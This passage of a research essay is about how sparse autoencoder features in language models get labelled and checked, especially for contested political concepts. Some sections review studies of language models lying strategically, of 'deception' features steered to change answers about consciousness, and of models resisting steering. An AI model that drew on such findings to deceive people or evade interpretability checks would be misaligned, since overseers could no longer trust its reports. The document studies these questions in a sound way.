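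The researchers also manually compared the ordinary label and the VocabProj description for 100 features. They were similar for 41 features. For 23, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the label, and for another 23, the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. The other 13 pairs had no clear connection. In one of the pairs that described different aspects, the label based on the activating text was "References to political events and milestones", while the promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. Raising that feature to make a model more political might instead make it produce many dates. Ordinary labels may match what features do even less often than these figures suggest, because the comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests.

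Two problems remain for contested concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer both the most promoted and the most suppressed tokens, and didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it. A feature that makes a model condemn extremism and one that stops it from doing so could therefore get the same description. The wording also still depends on the explainer. If the promoted tokens were "march", "banner" and "smash", it could label the feature "protest" or "extremism", and its value prior could affect which label it used as much as before.

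### Features with the same label and different effects

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested steering in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders and labels from Neuronpedia. It aimed to replicate the Anthropic study that first extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, not the later one on social bias. The basic method worked. Raising a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and raising one for regret and sadness made it write sorrowfully about summer.

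Other labels predicted a feature's effects poorly. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but had different effects. One responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers lowered its activity and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to the letters "mor", including in "morals". In these cases, the effects of steering matched what the features responded to, but the labels described neither correctly.

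The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. When a feature for tennis was raised slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only when the feature was raised further. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one, and raising it a little more began to damage the model's grammar. A researcher who tried only one setting could have concluded that either label was wrong.

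Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. They used a fixed random seed, so some of the odd outputs might not recur with a different one. The examples still show that a plausible label doesn't guarantee the expected effect, even for coffee. Labels for fairness or extremism are unlikely to be more reliable.

### Partisan features before and after alignment training

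The same feature can also have different effects in two versions of a model. Tam steered five features in both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 12 unfinished sentences and values of α from −6 to 6. She had labelled the features by reading tweets, so the experiment tests her labels rather than an explainer's.

Raising feature 9036, labelled "anti-Biden rhetoric", had the clearest effect. The base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, whereas without steering it had written that they were "not only a good idea, they are the law".

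The evidence is weaker for feature 19268, "progressive advocacy". Raising it made the base model call the same programmes a moral imperative, but the model already favoured them without steering. With and without steering, the model wrote that abortion access should be a right, and the steered version went on to criticise the Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding for abortion. That fits Tam's fuller description, "progressive legislative advocacy", but a single passage could also differ by chance.

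In the Instruct version, the same steering produced balanced text on every political prompt. Tam's conclusion that alignment training cut the connection between these directions and what the model writes may be too strong, because in her earlier study she changed the Instruct model's stance by steering it along the whole partisan direction that her party probe had learned. At the same setting, that direction moves the model's partisan score by 12.00, while feature 9036 moves it by 1.46. Much stronger steering with the single feature might also have had an effect.

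The partisan score itself isn't evidence of a feature's role. If ŵ is the partisan direction, steering changes the score by

α(d · ŵ)

which depends only on the angle between the two directions and the strength of the push. Nothing the model writes can affect it, so the change is identical in both versions. A feature that Tam associates with a style of writing moves the score by 1.29, almost as much as feature 9036. Only the generated text shows whether steering changed the model's politics.

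A label for what a feature does needs to specify the model. "Makes the model argue for conservative positions" might be a fair description of feature 9036 in the base version, but it would be wrong for the Instruct version at the strengths Tam tried.

### An argument that rests on the word "deception"

Yu and colleagues shifted questionnaire scores by steering moral features, and little beyond that result depends on how they labeled the features. Labels matter much more in a dispute over whether language models are sincere when they deny being conscious.

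Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and asked whether it was "subjectively conscious in this moment". In each trial, they steered two to four randomly chosen features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Characters pretending or feigning behavior". The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16 percent of 50 trials with them amplified.

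Berg and colleagues don't claim that the model is conscious. They suggest that, taken at face value, the result implies that models may be playing a role when they deny having experiences, rather than when they claim to have them. The inference has three premises:

1. Suppressing these features makes the model say that it is conscious, and amplifying them makes it deny this.
2. The features make the model deceive or play a role, so suppressing them makes it more sincere.
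3. Suppressing them doesn't change what the model represents as true about itself.

If all three are true, the model's claims to be conscious are closer than its denials to what it represents as true.

The experiment directly supports the first premise. The claim about sincerity depends on the labels being right about what the features do, but most of the labels read like descriptions of a topic.

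The features might instead represent the idea that something in the text is fake. Amplifying them might then lead the model to think the question is about pretence and answer that it is only a machine. Suppressing them might make it less likely to treat the strange instructions as a game, so it goes along with them. Suppression would then make the model say yes more often, as it did in the experiment, by making it more gullible rather than more honest.

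One reply from Berg and colleagues is that if the claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have produced more such claims, but it produced fewer. This is a good objection to one sceptical explanation, but it assumes that amplifying a feature labelled as roleplay increases roleplay. That may not hold, since in Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying the feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased the bias score.

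The paper's best evidence for the labels is a separate test with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This is some evidence that the features are related to truth. But the test compares two steered conditions, so amplification may have made the model worse without suppression making it more honest. A model can also repeat a misconception without lying if the misconception is common in its training data.

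Berg and colleagues also found that steering the features produced no claims of experience after three other prompts, including one about consciousness in general, and had little effect on the model's willingness to write violent or political content. Steering therefore doesn't simply switch off everything the model learned in safety training. But the lack of claims after the other prompts also counts against the idea that suppression made the model honest about a belief that it is conscious, because the model should then have expressed that belief after those prompts too. Berg and colleagues could answer that the self-focused prompt creates the state the model then reports, but in that case the steering result alone can't show that the report is accurate.

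### Whether "deception" features are active during deception

A more direct check on the labels is to observe the features while a model is lying. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which covers autoencoders for Llama and Gemma models, found that features automatically labelled as deception were rarely active when models lied strategically. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a "deception" label identifies the mechanism behind a model's lies.

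*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) got better results by picking features by hand. (A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what part of the model computes instead of reconstructing the model's activity.) The study found 112 deception features in a small Qwen model. Lowering the ten most common made the model answer honestly on every prompt it had answered deceptively, which is good evidence that those features play some part in deception.

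Raising the same ten features made the model deceptive on 21 percent of the prompts where it had been honest, but honest on half of those where it had been deceptive. So even with these features, raising them does not consistently increase deception. Perhaps deception needs a moderate level of these features, and raising them too far disrupts it.

### Replies to the consciousness result

The most thorough reply is Kaiser and Enderby's *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families about 50 general questions on sentience, then used classifiers to test whether the answers matched what the models represented as true. The classifiers were trained on the models' internal activity for questions with known answers, including some where the researchers had told the model to answer yes or no regardless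 of the truth.

Without any special prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.22 when asked about its own sentience. The most reliable classifier gave 0.20, so the classifier's result gave no sign that the denials were lies. Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-focused prompt similar to the one in the earlier study. It raised the model's probability of "yes" to 0.45, but the classifier's only to 0.22. The prompt seems to have changed the model's answers more than what the model represented as true.

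There are reasons for caution. The same prompt lowered Llama's probability of answering "yes" to questions about human sentience from 0.96 to 0.62, and the classifier's from 0.98 to 0.54, so it probably confused the model in general. For the smaller GPT-OSS model, the classifier's probability of "yes" rose somewhat under the prompt. Two of the three kinds of classifier also did badly when the researchers ordered the model to give a particular answer, because those classifiers largely followed what the model said.

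The "truth" in "truth classifier" is also a label, and it raises the same problem as "deception". A classifier that separates true from false answers about bruises and cities may not track what a model represents about its own experience. Kaiser and Enderby tested theirs on denials they had good reason to think were false. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about subjects such as fraud, the best classifier indicated that the true answer was yes. The deception labels have had less validation than this, but questions about knowledge of fraud are very different from questions about consciousness.

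They also offer a way to reconcile the two studies that challenges the third premise. Suppressing the features may move the model into a state in which it represents itself as sentient, rather than stop it from lying about whether it is. In that case, the labels could be partly right and the conclusion would still fail. They recommend reading the classifier during steering, which would help to test this.

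Noise from steering is a simpler possible explanation for the consciousness result, but it doesn't fit well. A forum post, *Introspection or confusion?*, reports that steering small models tends to push a confident "no" towards "yes", whatever the question. But noise should have a similar effect whether the features are turned up or down, and the two directions gave 16 and 96 percent.

No one seems to have published an exact replication of the steering experiment. Kaiser and Enderby didn't steer their models, and they used a slightly older Llama. Berg and colleagues ran theirs through an online service from Goodfire. The company had deprecated its interface and API by February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Replication should still be possible, because Goodfire released the autoencoders in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for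 Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A good replication would also steer unrelated features equally hard, and check whether the "deception" features make the model lie about facts that it otherwise states correctly.

### Damage, resistance and the choice of judge

Steering can change an answer by damaging the model. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a Goodfire tool that chooses and steers several features at once to produce a requested style. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 66 percent of general knowledge questions correctly when the prompt asked for the style, but only 46 percent when the tool steered it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 87 and 73 percent. When they steered the smaller model to be educational, its accuracy fell to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. Researchers who steer a feature labelled "fairness" and find more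 biased answers therefore need to check whether the model can still answer ordinary questions.

An intact general knowledge score doesn't show that a feature does anything, because a feature with no effect would also leave the score intact. Ronge and colleagues make this point about the range of −5 to 5 in Anthropic's study.

A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stops partway through a steered answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to its original task. Smaller models rarely did this. Steering a correctly labelled feature could therefore show little effect because the rest of the model compensates. A weak effect can also mean that the label is wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that steering supposed reasoning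 features produced minimal changes on benchmarks, which fits its other evidence that the features respond to cues that merely accompany reasoning.

Even a strong effect shows only what a feature can do when someone forces it to an unusual level. To learn what it normally does, researchers can switch it off on texts where it is already active and see what changes. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which an estimate based on a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of switching the feature off much better than its level of activity did.

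Finally, another language model often describes how the output changed. Sprejer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score style and coherence, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it both to write descriptions and to judge them. This matters little for judging whether a text is about coffee, but a model judging whether steering made a text more extremist may apply "extremist" the same way the explainer does, just as a scorer can.

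Multiple-choice answers don't need a judge, but they force the model to take a side, as Tam objects. People with different politics could instead count specific statements, such as recommendations to break the law, in steered and unsteered texts without knowing which were steered. They would probably agree on most of the counts, even if they disagreed about whether the steered texts were extremist.

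## Which label to publish when human judges disagree

Using human judges instead of a model removes one source of error, but it doesn't establish a right answer for the evaluative part of a label. People's answers depend partly on what they already believe, so a panel's verdict depends partly on who is on it.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, then surveyed their politics and attitudes. Five of the posts expressed what the researchers classed as anti-Black views, such as "Where is white history month?" People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those five posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Conservatives also gave these posts lower ratings than liberals did (a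 correlation of −0.44), but they rated posts in African American English as more toxic, so they weren't simply more lenient.

The link with political leaning is less secure than the link with beliefs. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, the racist-beliefs scale still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning had no clear effect on them. The scale's name is also open to dispute, because it covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some people who score highly would reject the word "racist". A different name would not change the correlation, but "racist beliefs" is itself a label on a contested concept, applied to the judges.

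Annotators' politics affects their answers to some questions more than others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a politically mixed group labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party affected how they classified a comment's subject, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which studied comments on LGBTQ+ news, Democrats and independents agreed with each other about which comments were positive more than either agreed with Republicans. Party made more difference than whether the annotators were LGBTQ+ themselves.

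The effect of annotators' politics on their labels can be small. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 people sorted posts about the 2024 US election into categories of harmful content. Annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14. Only three of the annotators were Republicans, and the study's definition of hate speech may explain some of the difference. It included damaging falsehoods about a person, so two people who disagreed about whether an accusation was true could label it differently even if they agreed about whether it was hateful.

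Experts have the same problem. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled news about the Israel–Palestine conflict according to which side it was biased against. Working alone, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences in weekly meetings and used the result as a single "human benchmark". Meetings are a good way to catch errors such as a misread headline, but if two of the three people share a view of the conflict, that view can become the published label, and nobody who uses the benchmark can recover the third person's reasons.

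*From Input to Output* (2026) provides the closest evidence for feature labels. Two researchers independently reviewed interpretations of 40 SAE features. Their plausibility ratings, on a five-point scale, were within one point of each other 92.5 percent of the time. They agreed 70 percent of the time when classifying the relation between a feature's inputs and its effects. This wasn't a study of political features, and two interpretability researchers may share many assumptions, so judges of political labels could well disagree more.

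### What low agreement can mean

Researchers often summarize agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges even if some of them skip items:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

For yes-or-no answers, D_o is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled the answers among the items at random. Alpha is 1 when the judges always agree, about 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

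Suppose ten judges read 100 reports of road blockades, 50 by climate campaigners and 50 by farmers, and decide whether each one describes extremism. If every judge tosses a coin, about half of the pairs of answers differ, as chance predicts, and alpha is about 0. Now suppose five judges call only the farmers extremist and the other five call only the campaigners extremist. Of the 45 possible pairs of judges, 25 come from opposite camps and disagree about every report, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 25/45, or 0.56. Half of all the answers are "yes", so the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is about 0.50, and alpha is 1 − 0.56/0.50, or about −0.11. Alpha is therefore slightly lower for ten careful, perfectly consistent judges than for ten who toss coins, even though it is 1 within each camp.

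Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, note that measures of agreement conflate ambiguous material with unreliable judges. Asking the same judges again helps to separate the two. Judges who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would contradict themselves about half the time, while judges split into two firm camps never would. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25 percent of the time, so some ordinary disagreement is noise. Some also comes from carelessness. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, workers often marked every category true or every category false.

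Alpha also tends to be low when a category is rare. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on 91 percent of their hate speech decisions, yet alpha was only 0.18. If two people each call a random 5 percent of posts hateful, they will agree about 90 percent of the time, because both nearly always answer "no".

Higher agreement among annotators does not rule out political influence. In the vaccine study, annotators agreed most about a comment's subject, which was the only question where party affected their answers. They agreed least about whether the writer had been vaccinated, perhaps because many comments leave this unclear.

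Comparing the camps' totals can fail too. In the blockade example, both camps call 50 reports extremist, so their rates are identical. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, show how opposite disagreements can cancel out in this way when researchers pool comments. They instead compare real groups of annotators, such as men and women, with random groups of the same sizes, to see which division better explains the polarization on each comment. Gender and race consistently explained some of this polarization in four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. But in the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers divided the annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough.

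In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) classifies disagreements by whether they can be resolved. Better guidelines can fix overlapping categories, and better screening can remove careless judges. No such remedy exists when people's evaluations differ systematically with their politics or identity, because nobody has made a mistake. She adds that many real cases contain both kinds.

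### Methods that keep the disagreement

A majority vote discards the minority's answers. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed an alternative for deciding whether online comments are toxic. They train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

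Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as in the original pool of annotators, and the juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one rating for everybody.

Someone still has to decide whose views count. With a jury, that person makes the choice openly, while the outcome of an ordinary majority vote depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator.

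Juries could also rate the texts that activate a feature. The publisher might then report, for example, that 70 percent of one jury and 15 percent of another would call those texts extremist. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for feature labels.

Xu and Jurgens describe several successors to jury learning. AART learns a list of numbers for each annotator from that person's past answers, and its training adjusts for fairness. DEM-MoE has specialized components for demographic groups, so it can model combinations such as older Black women. A third approach generates a small add-on to the language model for each annotator. All three need data on who gave which answer. Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership is often a poor guide to an individual's judgement. A model with little data on a group may also rely on stereotypes.

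Language models could also stand in for the jurors. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that they often predicted a group's average judgement better than human annotators, including those from the group. One member's opinion is a noisy guide to the group's average, which helps explain the result. The study also found conditions in which people did better. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, tested a method that needs less compute, adjusting a model's output as it classified tweets as left, centre or right. Accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent for one small model and from 47 to 67 percent for another. They present this as a way to match individual annotators, but they tested it on a dataset's standard labels, not on particular people's answers.

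For a contested feature label, simulated jurors would bring back the original difficulty, because a language model would once again be supplying the judgements.

### One descriptive label

A publisher could avoid the value judgment and write "road blockades by climate campaigners" instead of "extremist protest". The best argument for this policy is that people who disagree about the campaigners can all use ordinary activation tests to check everything in the label.

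The main objection to removing evaluative words from a label is that the label can become too general. "Extremist militants" and "freedom fighters" both become "armed groups", which might fit dozens of features and would add to the overlap between labels that McCann measured. Adding descriptive detail, such as what the groups did and where, can reduce the problem, but it takes more work than deleting an adjective.

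A purely descriptive label may not always be possible, if McDowell was right that no neutral description matches a thick concept exactly. But a label only has to match a feature's activity, which may have a simple description even if the concept of extremism doesn't. The hard case is a feature that is active on exactly what one community calls extremist, which the publisher could label "groups that British newspapers call extremist". Readers need to know how the newspapers use the word, so the label still depends on an evaluative concept. But the publisher doesn't endorse the newspapers' evaluation by using it, and someone who rejects that evaluation can still test the label.

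A descriptive label is usually possible, but it will still have political associations. Even "violent" may not be neutral. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, then applied it to protest photographs from an earlier study. The classifier predicted more favourable views from Republicans and conservatives for the photographs that the earlier study's annotators had scored as more violent.

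Removing every evaluative word can also make a label less accurate. If steering shows that a feature makes the model condemn armed groups, that effect belongs in the label. A labeler can write "makes the model condemn armed groups" without taking a position on those groups.

### Several labels with named supporters

Another policy is to publish "extremist protest" and "civil disobedience" side by side and record which judges or explainers chose each. Readers can then see that the wording is disputed, and a search for either term will find the feature. Sirotkina defends a similar approach for evaluative questions, called strong perspectivism, which treats the full range of answers as the result. Neuronpedia already follows part of this policy by listing each label under the name of the explainer that wrote it.

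Publishing several labels can make mistakes look like perspectives. Listing both published labels doesn't help for the GPT-2 feature that was active on commas, because neither mentions commas. Sirotkina herself recommends a single answer for factual questions, because keeping every answer can preserve noise as if it were a point of view. A sensible version of the policy would therefore publish one topic and several evaluations. It would also give counts, such as "14 of 20 judges", and avoid phrases like "the conservative label", since some conservatives will have chosen the other one.

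Human judges are also expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that each post takes 28 seconds at $15 an hour, which comes to about 12 cents. At that rate, having 20 judges each read 40 activating examples would cost about $93 per feature. Paulo and colleagues could write a million labels with Llama for $200, so publishers could afford human panels only for features that people plan to rely on.

### Examples without a label

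The publisher could also show the activating examples, the close negatives and the steering results, and let readers choose their own label, so that nobody else's wording affects how they interpret the evidence. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the examples first for much the same reason.

But nobody can search millions of features without words. Readers will also invent their own labels, which nobody will record or test. Examples aren't neutral either, because someone has to choose them. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the random draw of examples, the reliability of detection scores (ICC) was only 0.18 for one subject model and 0.07 for the other. Readers who see different draws may form different ideas of the feature.

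### The label as a hypothesis

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. Simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known. In one example, researchers look for features that predict how many people click on a headline. An explainer labels those features, and someone then reads the headlines and marks those that contain the labelled concept. If the marked headlines don't get more clicks, the hypothesis that the concept predicts clicks fails. At that stage, they write, "the activations are no longer needed".

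A label is a guess from a few dozen examples, and this policy treats it as one. An unreliable feature does less harm because the later test doesn't depend on it.

With a contested concept, however, annotators have to apply the disputed word themselves. Peng and colleagues list the label "Tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" for a feature found in congressional speeches. Supporters of a tax cut often say it will benefit everyone, so annotators from different parties might mark different speeches, and the test would partly measure their politics. They would more easily agree on "Speeches that describe a tax cut as benefiting the wealthy".

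The test also evaluates the concept against the texts rather than the feature, so a concept might predict clicks very well even if it misdescribes the feature that suggested it. That error matters to someone auditing a language model, though not to someone studying headlines. People may also reuse a label without treating it as a hypothesis, as happened when Li and colleagues trained explainers to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia.

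### An illustrative record

A publisher can combine these policies by using a descriptive label as a working hypothesis, listing competing labels with their sources, and publishing the examples and tests alongside all the labels.

Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist is a good starting point. It covers the corpus, how the pipeline sampled examples, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They designed it for comparing scores across papers, and it omits the prompt, the scorer and rival labels, all of which matter when the wording is in dispute.

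The record below adds them. It is an illustration, and the feature, the models, the texts and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 4,210 of 32,768, layer 18, subject model version 1.2 |
| Published label | Road blockades by climate campaigners (hypothesis) |
| Explainers | Model A, May 2026 version, and Model B, June 2026 version; 20 runs each |
| Prompt | "Describe what the marked texts have in common. Give topic, stance and evaluation separately. Write 'none' where the texts support no answer." |
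| Corpus | 10 million tokens of English-language news, 2015 to 2025 |
| Sampling | 40 examples per draw, ten from each quarter of the feature's range of activity |
| Draws | Five, with four runs of each explainer per draw |
| Text with strong activity | "Climate campaigners glued themselves to the ring road at dawn." |
| Text with weak activity | "Drivers waited two hours while police removed the activists." |
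| Close negative | "Farmers parked tractors across the ring road at dawn." |
| Rival labels | Extremist road blockades by climate campaigners (A, 9 runs); civil disobedience by climate campaigners who block roads (B, 7 runs); climate protest (A, 2 runs; B, 4 runs) |
| Scorers | Models C and D, from different companies; average reported |
| Stability | Published label's detection score against random texts: 0.91 to 0.96 across draws; ICC for a batch of 250 features: 0.31 |

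The ICC covers the whole batch, not just this feature. At 0.31 it is poor, so the scores are too unreliable to rank this feature against others. Readers can still compare the rival labels, because the scorers tested them all on the same texts.

Each test used 50 active texts and 50 inactive ones, so one text changes a score by 0.01.

| Label | Random texts | Farmers' blockades | Lawful climate marches |
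|---|---|---|---|
| Road blockades by climate campaigners | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Extremist road blockades by climate campaigners | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Civil disobedience by climate campaigners who block roads | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Climate protest | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

"Climate protest" wins on random texts but fails on lawful marches, where the feature is inactive. The other three labels are practically tied.

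The publisher also ran a steering test and asked 20 people whether the activating texts described extremism. Ten of them vote for left-wing parties and ten for right-wing parties. The last part of the record lists the evidence on each of the four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The published label scores at least 0.90 on all three tests | Supported |
| Stance | Active on 18 of 20 editorials against the blockades and 17 of 20 in favour | Supported: the feature takes neither side |
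| Evaluation | Labels with opposite evaluations score the same; left-wing judges answered "extremist" 15 percent of the time and right-wing judges 70 percent | Unsupported |
| Role | Raising the feature increased continuations about climate blockades from 2 to 61 in 100; accuracy on general knowledge fell from 68 to 66 percent | Supported for this model version and steering strength |

Agreement (alpha) was 0.24 across all 20 judges but about 0.60 within each political group, so carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. Recruiting more right-wing judges would raise the share of "extremist" answers without revealing anything new about the feature. Someone who considers the campaigners extremists can still find the feature by searching for the rival label "extremist", but the record contains no evidence that the word is justified.
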